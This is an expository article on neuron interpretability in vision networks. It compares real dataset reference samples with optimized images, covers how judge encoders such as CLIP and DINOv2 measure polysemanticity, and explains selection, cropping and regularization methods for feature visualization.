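# Visualizing neurons with real dataset images or with optimized images, and the in-distribution argument

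## Neurons, their pictures, and the encoders that compare them

An image-recognition network turns the pixels of an image into an output, such as the name of the object in it, through a long series of simple calculations. Training sets the numerical weights in these calculations, and the intermediate results come without labels. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to find out what those results mean. Researchers often start by picking one neuron, a single unit of the network, and gathering pictures that make it respond. *Feature Visualization* (Olah and Schubert, 2017) describes such pictures as examples of what a network, or a part of one, is "looking for". They can be real photographs from a dataset or images that a computer synthesizes for that one neuron. People can look at the pictures and draw conclusions, but researchers now also pass them to a second network, such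 as CLIP or DINOv2, to measure how alike the pictures are.

### Neurons and activations

A neuron's activation is the number it produces for a given input image. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, a convolutional network in which each neuron takes a weighted sum of activations in the previous layer and replaces any negative total with zero. Together, the layers from the pixels to a neuron compute a single function that maps an image to that neuron's activation.

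A convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position of the image, so each set of weights produces a grid of activations, called a channel. Some papers, including *Feature Visualization*, use "neuron" only for a single position in the grid, although most of the images in that article target whole channels. Here, "neuron" can mean either a single unit or a whole channel. For a channel, researchers need a rule that reduces the grid to one number per image. *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024), a paper about neurons with mixed meanings, uses the largest value in the grid.

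*Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual design of a vision transformer. The network cuts the image into non-overlapping square patches, typically 16 or 8 pixels wide, and turns each patch into a vector called a token. It adds one extra token, the class token, which gathers information from the whole image. An image of 224 by 224 pixels with 16-pixel patches gives 196 patch tokens and one class token. Self-attention layers then update each token using the other tokens, and feed-forward layers transform each token separately. The hidden units of the feed-forward layers are the nearest counterpart to the channels of a convolutional network. Each has one activation per token, so researchers must again choose a rule, such as taking the maximum over tokens, to get one number per image.

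None of these numbers can be interpreted on its own. A neuron's weights connect it to other unlabelled neurons, and guessing in words what it detects ("this one detects dogs") only lets researchers test ideas they already have. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues ran into this problem with a family of neurons that respond to coarse patterns on one side of their field of view and fine patterns on the other. The neurons confused them at first, but in retrospect seem to help find the edges of objects against blurred backgrounds. A picture that strongly activates a neuron gives researchers something to look at before they have a hypothesis. They still have to interpret the picture, and most of the problems arise at that step.

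### One neuron, two kinds of picture

Dreyer and colleagues studied ResNets (a family of convolutional networks) trained to classify photographs from the ImageNet dataset. Their paper opens with the example of a unit they call neuron 2. They ran real images through the network, kept the ones that activated the neuron most, and cropped each to the part that mattered for the activation. Some of the crops show hairy dogs and others show mazes.

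Reference samples are real dataset images, whole or cropped, that a researcher picks because they strongly activate a neuron. The studied network is the network that contains the neuron.

The alternative is an optimized image, which is made without a photograph. The researcher starts from random noise, calculates how a small change to each pixel would alter the neuron's activation, adjusts the pixels slightly to raise it, and repeats. Dreyer and colleagues made no optimized image of neuron 2, so their paper doesn't show whether one would contain fur, corridors or some blend. For a similar neuron in InceptionV1, known as 4e:55, *Feature Visualization* includes both real and optimized images. Optimizing several images at once and pushing them to differ from each other produced cats and foxes, but also cars.

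Neuron 2 and neuron 4e:55 are both polysemantic, which means that they respond to several unrelated features. A neuron that responds to only one feature is monosemantic, or "pure" in the vocabulary of Olah, Cammarata and colleagues. A neuron that fires for dog heads facing left and for dog heads facing right also responds to two distinct kinds of picture, but the two are related, so it is not polysemantic. The *Zoom In* glossary uses "multifaceted" for any neuron that responds to different cases, with polysemantic neurons as a special case.

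That line isn't always easy to draw. Neuron 2 could be said to respond to a winding texture that shaggy fur and the passages of a maze share. Dreyer and colleagues treat the two as separate features because they assume that each pure feature has its own circuit, a set of connected neurons in earlier layers that feeds the neuron. *Zoom In* rejects the shared-texture reading outright for 4e:55, because the optimized images contain the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs and the shiny fronts of cars, with no subtle common element. Olah and colleagues suspect that such mixtures form because a network can represent more features than it has neurons, provided the features rarely occur together.

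The term "feature visualization" is ambiguous. Olah and Schubert define it as "generating idealized examples", which covers optimized images but not reference samples. *Zoom In* also uses it narrowly, listing "feature visualization" and "dataset examples" as separate arguments about what a neuron does. Dreyer and colleagues use it broadly in *PURE*, where the feature visualizations in the experiments are all crops of real images. A reader who assumes the narrow meaning will misunderstand those experiments. From here on, "feature visualization" means any picture meant to show what a neuron encodes, and "reference sample" and "optimized image" name the specific kinds.

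### Why hand the comparison to an encoder

To tell whether neuron 2 is polysemantic, a person has to look at its pictures and judge how alike they are. This takes a minute for one neuron, but the ResNet-50 layer that Dreyer and colleagues examined has 2,048. At their 100 reference samples per neuron, that makes 204,800 crops for a single layer of a fairly small network. The largest network in *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) has 40 blocks with 8,192 hidden feed-forward units each, or 327,680 units in all.

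Human studies don't reach these numbers. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin and Goetschalckx (2026) collected more than 15,000 responses and kept the 13,400 from the 377 participants who passed quality checks. They used these to compare six vision transformers. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) reports that an earlier human study, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), cost $12,000, and describes such experiments as slow and noisy.

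*Scale Alone* released its human measurements as a dataset, intended to help others learn to predict how interpretable people find a neuron. The paper also tested two simple predictors: whether the activation has a sharp, localized peak within the image, and how rarely the neuron fires. Neither was meaningfully related to the human results.

Comparing the pictures themselves looked more promising. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features* reran the human experiments in software, replacing the participants with several measures of image similarity. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) defined computable scores for how clearly a neuron's example images share a theme and how many distinct meanings they contain, and used user studies to check the scores against human perception. *PURE* also compares images computationally, mainly with CLIP.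 It explicitly assumes that such encoders are ideal indicators of what humans find interpretable, and leaves the check against human feedback to future work.

### Embeddings and distances

An encoder is a network that turns an image into a fixed-length list of numbers, called an embedding. The largest DINOv2 model produces 1,536 numbers per image. Each embedding is a point in a space with that many dimensions, and researchers treat images with nearby points as similar. An encoder used this way is a judge encoder. It is separate from the studied network, and its training determines which images it places close together.

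There are two common ways to compare embeddings $a$ and $b$. Euclidean distance is the length of the straight line between them:

$$d(a,b) = \sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - b_i)^2}$$

Cosine similarity, which *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) gives in its account of CLIP, depends only on the angle between the two vectors:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite.

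The two measures can disagree. Take the vectors (3, 4), (6, 8) and (4, 3). The pair (3, 4) and (6, 8) point in exactly the same direction, so their cosine similarity is 1, yet they lie 5 units apart. The pair (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine similarity of 0.96 and lie only about 1.4 units apart. Euclidean distance makes (4, 3) the closer neighbour of (3, 4), and cosine similarity makes it (6, 8). The disagreement disappears if one first scales every vector to length 1, because then

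$$d(a,b)^2 = 2 - 2\cos(a,b)$$

and both measures rank all pairs identically. Dreyer and colleagues use Euclidean distance between CLIP embeddings. Their formula contains no scaling step, so if they skipped it, differences in vector length also entered their scores.

The calculation covers every pair of a neuron's pictures. Small distances between all pairs suggest a monosemantic neuron, whereas two tight groups that lie far apart, as one would hope to see for the dogs and the mazes, suggest a polysemantic one.

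### How CLIP and the DINO models learn

CLIP learns from images paired with text. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, gathered 400 million such pairs from the internet and trained two encoders together, one for images and one for texts, with embeddings in a shared space. At each step they took a batch of $N$ pairs and compared every image with every text. Training raises the cosine similarity of the $N$ true pairs and lowers it for the $N^2 - N$ false ones. With $u_i$ for the embedding of image $i$ and $t_i$ for the embedding of its text, the loss for that image is

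$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{\exp(\cos(u_i,t_i)/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} \exp(\cos(u_i,t_k)/\tau)}$$

where $\tau$ is a learned constant that controls how sharply the loss separates good matches from bad. A mirror-image term asks each text to find its image. The batches held 32,768 pairs, so every image had 32,767 wrong texts to compete with the right one.

This loss matches images to texts and never compares two images directly. Two photographs of dogs end up near each other because both have to be close to texts about dogs. The similarity between images that a judge encoder has to supply is therefore a by-product of this matching.

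The DINO models learn from images alone. In the original method of Caron and colleagues, two networks of the same design, the student and the teacher, receive different crops of one image. The teacher gets only large crops, while the student also gets small ones, which may show no more than a corner of the scene. Each network outputs a probability distribution over a set of categories that no human has defined, and training adjusts the student so that its distribution matches the teacher's:

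$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_k p_{\text{teacher}}(k)\,\log p_{\text{student}}(k)$$

The teacher's weights are a slowly moving average of the student's past weights, and the teacher has no training signal of its own. This set-up has a trivial solution, which is to give the same output for every image. Two adjustments to the teacher's output prevent this. One stops any single category from dominating, and the other keeps the distribution over categories from becoming uniform. The trained encoder gives similar outputs for different views of the same scene.

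DINOv2, the version used in *PURE*, adds a patch-level task. In *DINOv2*, Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) hide some image patches from the student and train it to match the teacher's output for those patches. They trained on 142 million images, chosen from a large web collection for their similarity to images in curated datasets, including ImageNet. For DINOv3, Siméoni and colleagues used 1,689 million images from public Instagram posts and added other data, including ImageNet.

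The difference in training affects which images count as alike. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data or Language Supervision*, trained a CLIP and a DINO model with the same architecture on the same 10 million images, then looked for image pairs whose cosine similarity was above 0.8 in one model and below 0.5 in the other. Pairs that were similar only in CLIP tended to share a type of object or a piece of written text, while pairs that were similar only in DINO tended to share colours and style. The models were small by current standards, but the same set of pictures could plausibly score as coherent with one judge encoder and scattered with the other.

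All of this training used images collected from datasets and the web, and an optimized image that began as random noise may resemble little in those collections. That is a reason to give a judge encoder reference samples, but it doesn't establish which pictures best help a person understand the neuron or which ones show what drives its activation.

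## Reference samples: how they are chosen and what they can hide

To collect reference samples, a researcher runs every image in a dataset through the network, records how strongly the neuron responds to each, and keeps the images that produce the strongest responses. These samples can only show what the dataset contains, and they may be a poor guide to how the neuron responds to other images.

### From a grid of activations to the top k

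Let $z_i(x)$ be a channel's activation at position $i$ of its grid for an image $x$. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, describe two common ways to turn the grid into a single score:

$$T_{\max}(x) = \max_i z_i(x), \qquad T_{\text{sum}}(x) = \sum_i z_i(x)$$

Images can rank differently depending on whether each grid is summarized by its maximum or its sum. Suppose image A gives the grid (9, 0, 0, 0) and image B gives (4, 4, 4, 4). A ranks first by maximum, 9 to 4, but B ranks first by sum, 16 to 9. The mean gives the same order as the sum if all the grids are the same size.

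The sum favours images in which the feature appears in many places, such as a texture that covers a wall. The maximum favours images with one strong response, which may come from a small part of the picture and be hard to find. Achtibat and colleagues cite earlier work in which the sum suited simple features and the maximum suited complex ones. They also point out that negative activations can cancel positive ones in the sum, unless the negative ones are set to zero first.

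The researcher then sorts the images by score and keeps the first $k$. Dreyer and colleagues use the maximum as the score, while Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, use the mean. Oikarinen and Weng note that MILAN, a tool that describes neurons in words, relies on only the top 15 images; *PURE* uses 100. Two papers can therefore show different "top images" for the same neuron.

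### Choosing by relevance to the output

A neuron can activate strongly on an image even if the network makes little use of that activation. Achtibat and colleagues therefore propose ranking images by the neuron's relevance to the output, a method they call Relevance Maximization.

They calculate relevance with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts from the network's score for one class and works backwards. At each layer it divides a unit's relevance among the units below in proportion to what each contributed:

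$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j} R_j$$

Here $R_j$ is the relevance of unit $j$, $z_{ij}$ is the contribution of unit $i$ to unit $j$, and $z_j$ is the sum of all contributions to unit $j$. The relevance of unit $i$ is the sum of the relevance it receives from every unit above it.

Under this rule, the relevance of a neuron in the last layer before the output is its activation times its weight to the chosen class. For example, a hypothetical neuron might have a weight of 0.1 to the class "maze" and 0.5 to the class "dog". If its activation is 10 on a photograph of a maze, its relevance to "maze" is 1. If its activation is 6 on a photograph of a dog, its relevance to "dog" is 3. The maze photograph then ranks first by activation, but the dog photograph ranks first by relevance.

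Relevance also depends on the chosen class, so a single neuron can have several sets of reference samples. For example, one channel in VGG-16, an older convolutional network, seems to respond to fur. Achtibat and colleagues show the 12 image segments in which this channel was most relevant to the class "dog".

I would not call either ranking the correct one, because they answer different questions.

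Relevance selection suits a researcher who wants to know what the network uses a neuron for. It can leave out images that strongly activate the neuron if the neuron barely affects the chosen class's score on them. Those images help show whether the neuron is polysemantic. Dreyer and colleagues rank images by activation, although Dreyer also co-wrote the relevance paper.

### Cropping to the part that matters

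One ResNet neuron in Dreyer and colleagues responds to vegetation on the horizon. Its top images also contain aeroplanes and boats, so a person who saw the whole photographs might well guess that it detects vehicles. A judge encoder has the same problem, because its embedding represents the whole image. Two photographs with the same strip of trees could have embeddings that are far apart because one has a boat in front and the other a plane.

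Cropping is meant to remove these distractions. Dreyer and colleagues follow a procedure from Achtibat and colleagues:

1. Attribute the activation to pixels. Starting from the largest activation in the channel's grid, LRP works back to the image and gives each pixel a number for its contribution.
2. Smooth the result. A Gaussian filter replaces each number with a weighted average of the numbers around it, so that single stray pixels count for less.
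3. Normalize. Dividing by the largest value makes the peak equal to 1.
4. Apply a threshold $T$, and ignore every pixel below it.
5. Crop the image to the area that remains.

Dreyer and colleagues used a filter 5 pixels wide and a threshold of 0.01 for the images they gave to CLIP and DINOv2. Suppose a row of six pixels has smoothed attributions of 0, 0.02, 0.6, 3.0, 0.9 and 0.01. Dividing by the peak of 3.0 gives roughly 0, 0.007, 0.2, 1, 0.3 and 0.003, and the threshold keeps the three values above 0.01. A threshold of 0.4 would keep only the peak. Because the threshold in *PURE* is so low, it keeps even a pixel with a fiftieth of the peak attribution, and a crop can include a good deal of background.

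For the pictures in their figures, the same researchers used a much wider filter of 51 pixels and darkened the area below the threshold. They didn't apply this mask to the images for the encoders because they were concerned that masks would be unlike the encoders' training data. More recently, *NeuronEye* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows the top patches for sparse autoencoder features (learned directions in a layer's activations, which researchers use in place of neurons) and also masks the regions that don't activate each feature.

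Crops can mislead too. In *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024) criticize an earlier method, FALCON, for relying on crops alone, because this favours local features over ones that involve the whole scene. A neuron that responds to the layout of a kitchen might be represented by pictures of taps and cupboard doors. Their method adds crops of the top images to the dataset alongside the whole images and ranks them all by activation. A crop then has to activate the neuron on its own to reach the top, which is a useful check on whether the attribution found the right part.

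### Features that occur together

Cropping works best when the feature and the distraction are in different parts of the image. Often they aren't, and then the top images can support the wrong explanation.

A hypothetical dataset has 10,000 photographs, of which 200 show railway tracks, and 190 of those also show a train. A neuron responds only to the tracks, and the strength of its response doesn't depend on whether a train is present. A researcher who looks at the 20 images that activate it most should expect about 19 to show a train. There is roughly a one in three chance that all 20 do, and then every image would fit the wrong conclusion that the neuron detects trains. Cropping the images around the tracks may not help much, since the crops will often include the train's wheels.

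Looking at more images helps a little. Among the top 100, about five should show empty tracks, and the chance of seeing none is below 1%. But a viewer could easily dismiss five exceptions as noise. A larger dataset with the same mixture doesn't help, because 95% of its track photographs would still include trains. The researcher needs a dataset in which tracks often appear without trains, such as one with many photographs of disused railway lines.

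The most informative images in the original dataset may be ones that the top-$k$ search cannot return. Suppose the dataset also contains 60 photographs of trains at platforms, with the tracks out of sight, and the neuron does not respond to any of them. These photographs count against the explanation that the neuron detects trains far more directly than a few pictures of empty tracks do. FALCON looks for such cases. According to Bai and colleagues, it finds images that resemble the top ones but activate the neuron only weakly.

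Bai and colleagues instead make new images. A language model proposes five candidate descriptions of the neuron, a text-to-image model produces ten pictures for each, and the studied network processes all fifty. The method favours descriptions whose pictures activate the neuron most. In the invented case, pictures of "empty railway tracks" should activate the neuron more than pictures of "a train in a field". The test depends on the pictures matching their descriptions, however, and a generator trained mostly on images of trains on tracks may draw tracks under the train in the field.

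Location can't separate some features, such as the colour and shape of the same object. Achtibat and colleagues give the example of a bird, the northern flicker. An attribution map can mark its eye and the red stripe on its head without showing whether colour or shape mattered. Reference samples that share one property and differ in the other can settle the question, if the dataset contains them.

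### A different dataset can give a different answer

The best-known demonstration of this problem comes from a language model. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) examined the ten sentences that most activated a given neuron in BERT, a network that produces embeddings of text. For neuron 221 in the last layer, the top sentences from a set of Quora questions were about the meanings of songs. Those from a Wikipedia-based dataset described events and began with a date, and those from a collection of novels described people taking out or handing over objects. Each set on its own would have suggested a clear but different explanation of the neuron.

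Across four datasets, the researchers found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. I think the result of their control experiment is more worrying for anyone who relies on top samples.

Two annotators looked for patterns in the sentences furthest along random directions in the embedding space. Both saw a pattern in 27 of 33 random directions, compared with 20 of 25 neurons and 4 of 29 random sets of sentences. A shared theme among a neuron's top samples is therefore weak evidence that the neuron itself encodes that theme.

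Bolukbasi and colleagues offer a two-part explanation. Each dataset occupies its own region of the embedding space, so the sentences furthest in any direction come from different regions for different datasets. Within a region, similar sentences lie close together, so those at its edge tend to resemble each other whatever the direction represents. They add that people sometimes see patterns that aren't there.

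The paper leaves to future work whether image networks show the same effect to the same degree. The reasoning carries over fairly directly, though, because a collection of photographs of animals and household objects also covers only part of what a network could receive, and image embeddings also place similar pictures together.

As a remedy, Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend repeating the search on several datasets. For most pairs of datasets, the activations of the top ten sentences did not overlap, so a single ranking of the pooled data could consist mostly of sentences from one source. Ranking each dataset separately avoids this. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) takes a related approach with The Pile, a text collection built from many smaller datasets, and counts how many of these contribute to each neuron's top examples. Every set of top examples in the study came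 from at least two. The paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its maximum only in one kind of text.

### The neglected middle of the activation range

Even with an ideal dataset, the top images are a tiny share of the images that activate a neuron. Oikarinen and Weng measured how much of a neuron's effect they account for. They set each channel of a ResNet-50 to zero, one at a time, and recorded how the network's accuracy and loss changed on each ImageNet validation image. The impact $I(x)$ combines the two changes for image $x$. With the images in order of activation, the share of impact that belongs to the top fraction $\beta$ is

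$$TI(\beta) = \frac{\sum_{x \,\in\, \text{top } \beta} |I(x)|}{\sum_{\text{all } x} |I(x)|}$$

If every image mattered equally, $TI(\beta)$ would equal $\beta$. The averages were as follows:

| Images included | First layer | Last group of layers | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.03% (15 images) | 0.054% | 0.319% | 0.258% |
| Top 0.2% (100 images) | 0.319% | 2.007% | 1.522% |
| Top 2% | 2.743% | 13.59% | 10.22% |
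| Top 10% | 12.42% | 39.38% | 31.42% |
| Top 50% | 55.23% | 84.55% | 77.46% |

The top 100 images account for about 1.5% of a neuron's impact but only 0.2% of the images, so their average impact is over seven times the average for all images. The formula adds up absolute values, so tiny changes in either direction on thousands of images contribute to the total. Most of a neuron's effect lies outside the top images, but those images may still give the right idea of what the neuron does.

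How misleading a neuron's top images are depends on what the other images contain. Oikarinen and Weng give two examples from the last group of layers. Neuron 140 responds to birds at all activation levels, though the type of bird varies with the level, so its top images would be incomplete but not badly misleading. Neuron 136 responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones, so its top images would leave out the animals entirely.

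This matters for any measure of polysemanticity that uses only top images. If the dog-and-maze neuron activated above 8 for every maze and between 4 and 6 for every dog, and the dataset had 150 mazes, the top 100 images would all be mazes. Their embeddings would lie close together, and the neuron would appear monosemantic. Even a very good judge encoder couldn't correct this, because it would never receive a picture of a dog.

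The simplest remedy is to divide the activation range into bands and show samples from each. Oikarinen and Weng go further and fit a formula to the whole range. It predicts the activation as a weighted sum of concepts:

$$s(x) = \sum_j w_j \, P(c_j \mid x)$$

where $P(c_j \mid x)$ is the probability that concept $c_j$ is present in the image. The probabilities come from human labels or from SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP. For neuron 136 the largest weights go to snowmobiles, skis and sleds. The method uses at most ten concepts per neuron, and the researchers test each explanation by how well it predicts activations on images they held back. This gives up some of the appeal of pictures, which let a viewer notice something that no list of concepts includes. Samples from the middle of the range also tend to be harder for people to make sense of, as Oikarinen and Weng acknowledge with reference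 to earlier experiments.

The least activating images can be informative too. In *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) studied neurons in the visual cortex of macaques using a "digital twin", a network that predicts the responses of the recorded neurons. They took the 15 most and 15 least activating images for each neuron. A language model turned captions of these images into a description of what excites and what suppresses the neuron, and an image generator produced new pictures to test the description. In area V4, pictures of the exciting features pushed the predicted response of 96.1% of neurons above the 95th percentile for natural images, and pictures of the suppressing features pushed 97.6% below the 5th percentile.

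The least activating images can reveal what suppresses a neuron. Unlike FALCON's near misses, though, they may have too little in common with the top images to help tell whether the neuron responds to tracks or trains. Many artificial networks also have layers that replace negative values with zero, so thousands of images can tie for the lowest activation and would have to be ranked by their values before that step.

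### Features that the dataset lacks

A top-$k$ search always returns $k$ images, even if none of them contains the feature that the neuron responds to most. If a neuron detects X-ray images and the dataset has only holiday photographs, the search will return the holiday photographs that activate the neuron most. They might share a property, such as high contrast, and a viewer couldn't tell from them that other kinds of images would activate the neuron more strongly.

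A larger dataset helps with features that are rare but not absent. If a feature appears in one image in 100,000, a dataset of 50,000 images has about a 60% chance of containing no example. The 1.2 million images that Lad and colleagues searched would contain about 12 on average. They argue that traditional experiments, which show a neuron hundreds or thousands of images, can miss what activates it most strongly and make it seem less interpretable than it is. But 12 examples would fill only a small part of a top 100, so it helps to check the activations as well as the images. A sharp drop after the twelfth image would suggest that the rest show something else.

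If a data source never contains a feature, more data from that source won't supply it. Yan and colleagues found a related limit in their sparse autoencoder features, which they learned from VQAv2, a dataset of questions about everyday photographs. Using these features to steer a vision-language model towards the parts of an image that matter for a question improved results on several general tests, but lowered accuracy on a set of medical questions from 65.30% to 63.10%. The researchers attribute the drop to medical concepts missing from the features. This is indirect evidence about reference samples, because the dataset shaped the features themselves as well as the pictures of them. The researchers also discard any feature that is active on too few distinct images, so a feature that is rare in everyday photographs but common in medical scans could be removed before anyone looked at its pictures.

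## Optimized images: how they are made and what they add

When no image in a dataset shows the feature a neuron responds to most, a researcher can try to construct an optimized image that does, using a method usually called activation maximization. The result doesn't have to resemble anything that exists, so it can show features the dataset lacks, but it can also be a meaningless pattern that happens to activate the neuron.

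### The objective and the loop

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, began with the search for reference samples and saw two difficulties: deciding how many samples to keep, and working out what they have in common. They then pointed out that nothing obliges a researcher to search only among existing images. If $a(x)$ is the neuron's activation for image $x$, one can look for the best image of any kind:

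$$x^* = \arg\max_{\|x\|=\rho} a(x)$$

Here $\|x\|$ is the length of the image as a vector of pixel values, and $\rho$ is a fixed number. Without a limit on length, the computer could often raise the activation just by making the pixel values larger.

Many later versions use penalties in place of the fixed length. Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, a paper on editing networks through their learned features, maximizes

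$$a(x) - \lambda_{2}\|x\|^2 - \lambda_{TV}\,TV(x)$$

The first penalty grows with the pixel values. The second, total variation, grows with the differences between neighbouring pixels. The two $\lambda$ values set the weight of each penalty.

The computer climbs towards a high value of this objective by gradient ascent. The gradient contains one number for each pixel value, which gives the rate at which the objective would change if that value rose slightly. Training a network relies on the same kind of calculation, but it adjusts the weights. Here the weights stay fixed and the image changes:

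1. Fill the image with random noise.
2. Run it through the network and calculate the objective.
3. Calculate the gradient with respect to the pixels.
4. Move every pixel value a small step in the direction that raises the objective.
5. Repeat for a set number of steps, or until the activation stops rising.

The loop can get stuck at an image that is better than all slight variations of it but worse than some quite different image. Erhan and colleagues tried nine random starting images for each unit and found, to their surprise, that most led to roughly the same picture. But their networks were small, and their images were 28 by 28 pixels or fewer. In a larger network, a single optimized image can be badly incomplete, as it is for neuron 4e:55, which responds to both cats and cars.

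The researcher also has to choose whether to maximize one position in a channel, the whole channel, or the network's output for a class. For classes, *Feature Visualization* reports better pictures from maximizing the raw score than the probability. A common explanation is that the probability of "dog" can rise because the image has become less like a cat, even if it looks no more like a dog.

### A unit with two inputs

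A unit with only two inputs shows why optimized images tend to produce higher activations than real ones. Suppose its weights are (3, 4), so that its activation is $3x_1 + 4x_2$, and only inputs of length 1 or less are allowed. The activation is highest for (0.6, 0.8), the input of length 1 that points in the same direction as the weights, which gives $3 \times 0.6 + 4 \times 0.8 = 5$. Erhan and colleagues note that the best input for a first-layer unit in their networks is likewise always proportional to the unit's weights.

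Now suppose the dataset holds only (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their activations are 3 and 4, so (0, 1) is the top reference sample. Gradient ascent starts at (1, 0), takes steps of 0.1 times the gradient and rescales the input to length 1 after each step. The first step raises the activation from 3 to 4.04, which is already higher than the activation of either dataset sample. The next two steps raise it to 4.56 and 4.80, and it then approaches 5.

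This has little to do with the particular weights. The dataset $D$ is a small part of the set $X$ of all allowed images, so

$$\max_{x \in X} a(x) \;\ge\; \max_{x \in D} a(x)$$

The two sides are equal only if the dataset contains a best possible image. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and a photograph is very unlikely to have the ideal setting for all of them.

A heavily penalized optimized image may activate a neuron less than the best photograph does. If a penalty of $\lambda\|x\|^2$ replaces the limit on length in the example above, the best input is $(3, 4)/(2\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 2.5$, this is (0.6, 0.8) again. With $\lambda = 5$, it is (0.3, 0.4), which gives an activation of 2.5, less than either real input gives.

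From the reference sample (0, 1), a researcher might conclude that the unit responds only to the second input. The optimized input shows that it uses both. But if the two inputs never occur together in the real world, the unit never reaches 5 in practice, and the reference samples are the better guide to its ordinary behaviour.

### Why the bare method produces noise

As *Feature Visualization* shows, plain gradient ascent on a real image network usually produces an image that activates the neuron strongly but is full of noise and fine, nonsensical patterns. These patterns seem closely related to adversarial examples, images with tiny changes that make a network give a wrong answer.

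The number of pixels explains part of this. A linear unit might be connected to all 150,528 values, with an average absolute weight of 0.01. Changing every value by 0.01 in the direction that raises the unit's output then adds only 0.0001 per value on average, but about 15 in total. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a person would barely notice the change. Neighbouring weights can have different signs, so the change can look like noise. Most neurons are not linear in the pixels, but they are roughly linear over small changes, so tiny contributions can add up in the same way.

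The design of convolutional networks also adds patterns. Some layers move their filters by more than one position at a time. If a filter is three pixels wide and moves two pixels at a time, it covers pixels alternately once and twice, so every other pixel tends to get a larger gradient. In two dimensions this produces a checkerboard. Pooling layers, which merge neighbouring values, have a similar effect. *Feature Visualization* says these operations are an important part of the explanation for the noise, but that nobody fully understands the noise. After many optimization steps, some of the real feature tends to appear too, but the noise still dominates the image.

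### Blur, shifts and waves

Total variation targets the noise directly. In a single row of pixels, it is the sum of the differences between neighbours, ignoring their signs. The row 0, 1, 0, 1 has a total variation of 3, and the row 0, 0, 1, 1 has a total variation of 1. Both rows have the same length as vectors, so a penalty on length treats them equally, while a penalty on total variation favours the smoother one. For a whole image, Flovik uses

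$$TV(x) = \sum_{p} \sqrt{v_p^2 + h_p^2}$$

where $p$ runs over the pixel values in every colour channel, apart from the last row and column, $v_p$ is the difference between a value and the one below it, and $h_p$ is the difference between that value and the one to its right. Blurring the image at every step works similarly, because it weakens fine patterns more than coarse ones. Both remedies also weaken real edges. If a neuron detects thin stripes, its optimized image may lose the very stripes that matter. A bilateral filter, which smooths an image but preserves strong edges, reduces this problem slightly.

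A different remedy is to shift, rotate and rescale the image by small random amounts before each step. The computer then looks for an image that works well on average over many transformations $T$:

$$\max_x \; \mathbb{E}_T\big[a(T(x))\big]$$

The activation that a fine pattern produces often depends on its exact alignment with the network's grid. For example, a unit with weights (−1, 1, −1, 1) has an activation of 2 for the row 0, 1, 0, 1. Shifting the pattern by one pixel, to 1, 0, 1, 0, changes the activation to −2, so the average over the two positions is zero. In contrast, a neuron that detects dogs' ears should respond about equally when an ear moves by one pixel.

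Researchers can also change how they represent the image. Any image is a sum of waves, from broad changes in brightness to ripples one or two pixels wide. In the Fourier method, the computer adjusts the strengths of these waves instead of the pixels, after scaling them so that all frequencies have equal energy. Broad waves carry most of the energy in photographs, so each step changes the coarse structure more than a step on raw pixels would. *Feature Visualization* also separates the colours in a similar way, so that they vary independently.

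Unlike a penalty, the Fourier method doesn't change the objective, so the same image still has the highest activation. It changes the path the optimization takes, and therefore the image it ends at. It isn't clear whether the method only speeds up the search or also keeps it away from noisy solutions, but it does seem to reduce noise when used without any other remedy.

Researchers developed these remedies over about eight years. In 2009, Erhan and colleagues used only the fixed length. Total variation, blurring and random shifts all appeared in 2015, and *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* combined several new constraints that year to get more recognizable pictures. In 2016, Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues optimized the input to a trained image generator instead of the pixels. *Feature Visualization* combined the Fourier method with random transformations in 2017.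 Later methods, such as MACO, VITAL and those that use diffusion models, try other ways to make the images more natural.

An optimized image depends partly on choices that have nothing to do with the neuron. The standard recipe in *Feature Visualization*, for example, has 2,560 steps, and each one pads the image, shifts it by up to 16 pixels, rescales it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees, shifts it again by up to 8 pixels and crops the padding. The problem is greatest with a trained generator, because a viewer may not know which parts of the picture come from the neuron and which from the generator. A generator trained only on portraits, for instance, might produce a face for a neuron that responds to any oval.

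### What a dataset search cannot do

*Feature Visualization* argues that optimization separates the things that cause a neuron to fire from those that merely accompany the causes. For example, about 19 of the top 20 photographs for the neuron that responds to railway tracks show a train. If the train has no effect on the activation, the gradient does not push the image toward including one, so the optimized image should contain tracks and no train.

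If the network has learned to use the accompanying feature, however, that feature will also appear in the optimized images. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained simple classifiers to find the direction in a ResNet-50 layer that corresponds to a concept such as "car". They then made optimized images for these directions, much as one would for a neuron. The images for "car" seemed to contain road and vegetation. They next trained a second classifier on car-free photographs that the first had misclassified as cars, and removed the part of the "car" direction that the two classifiers shared. Road and vegetation were far less prominent in the new optimized images, so the original direction had partly detected them. The top photographs for "car" also had roads in them, but they probably would have even if the direction detected only cars.

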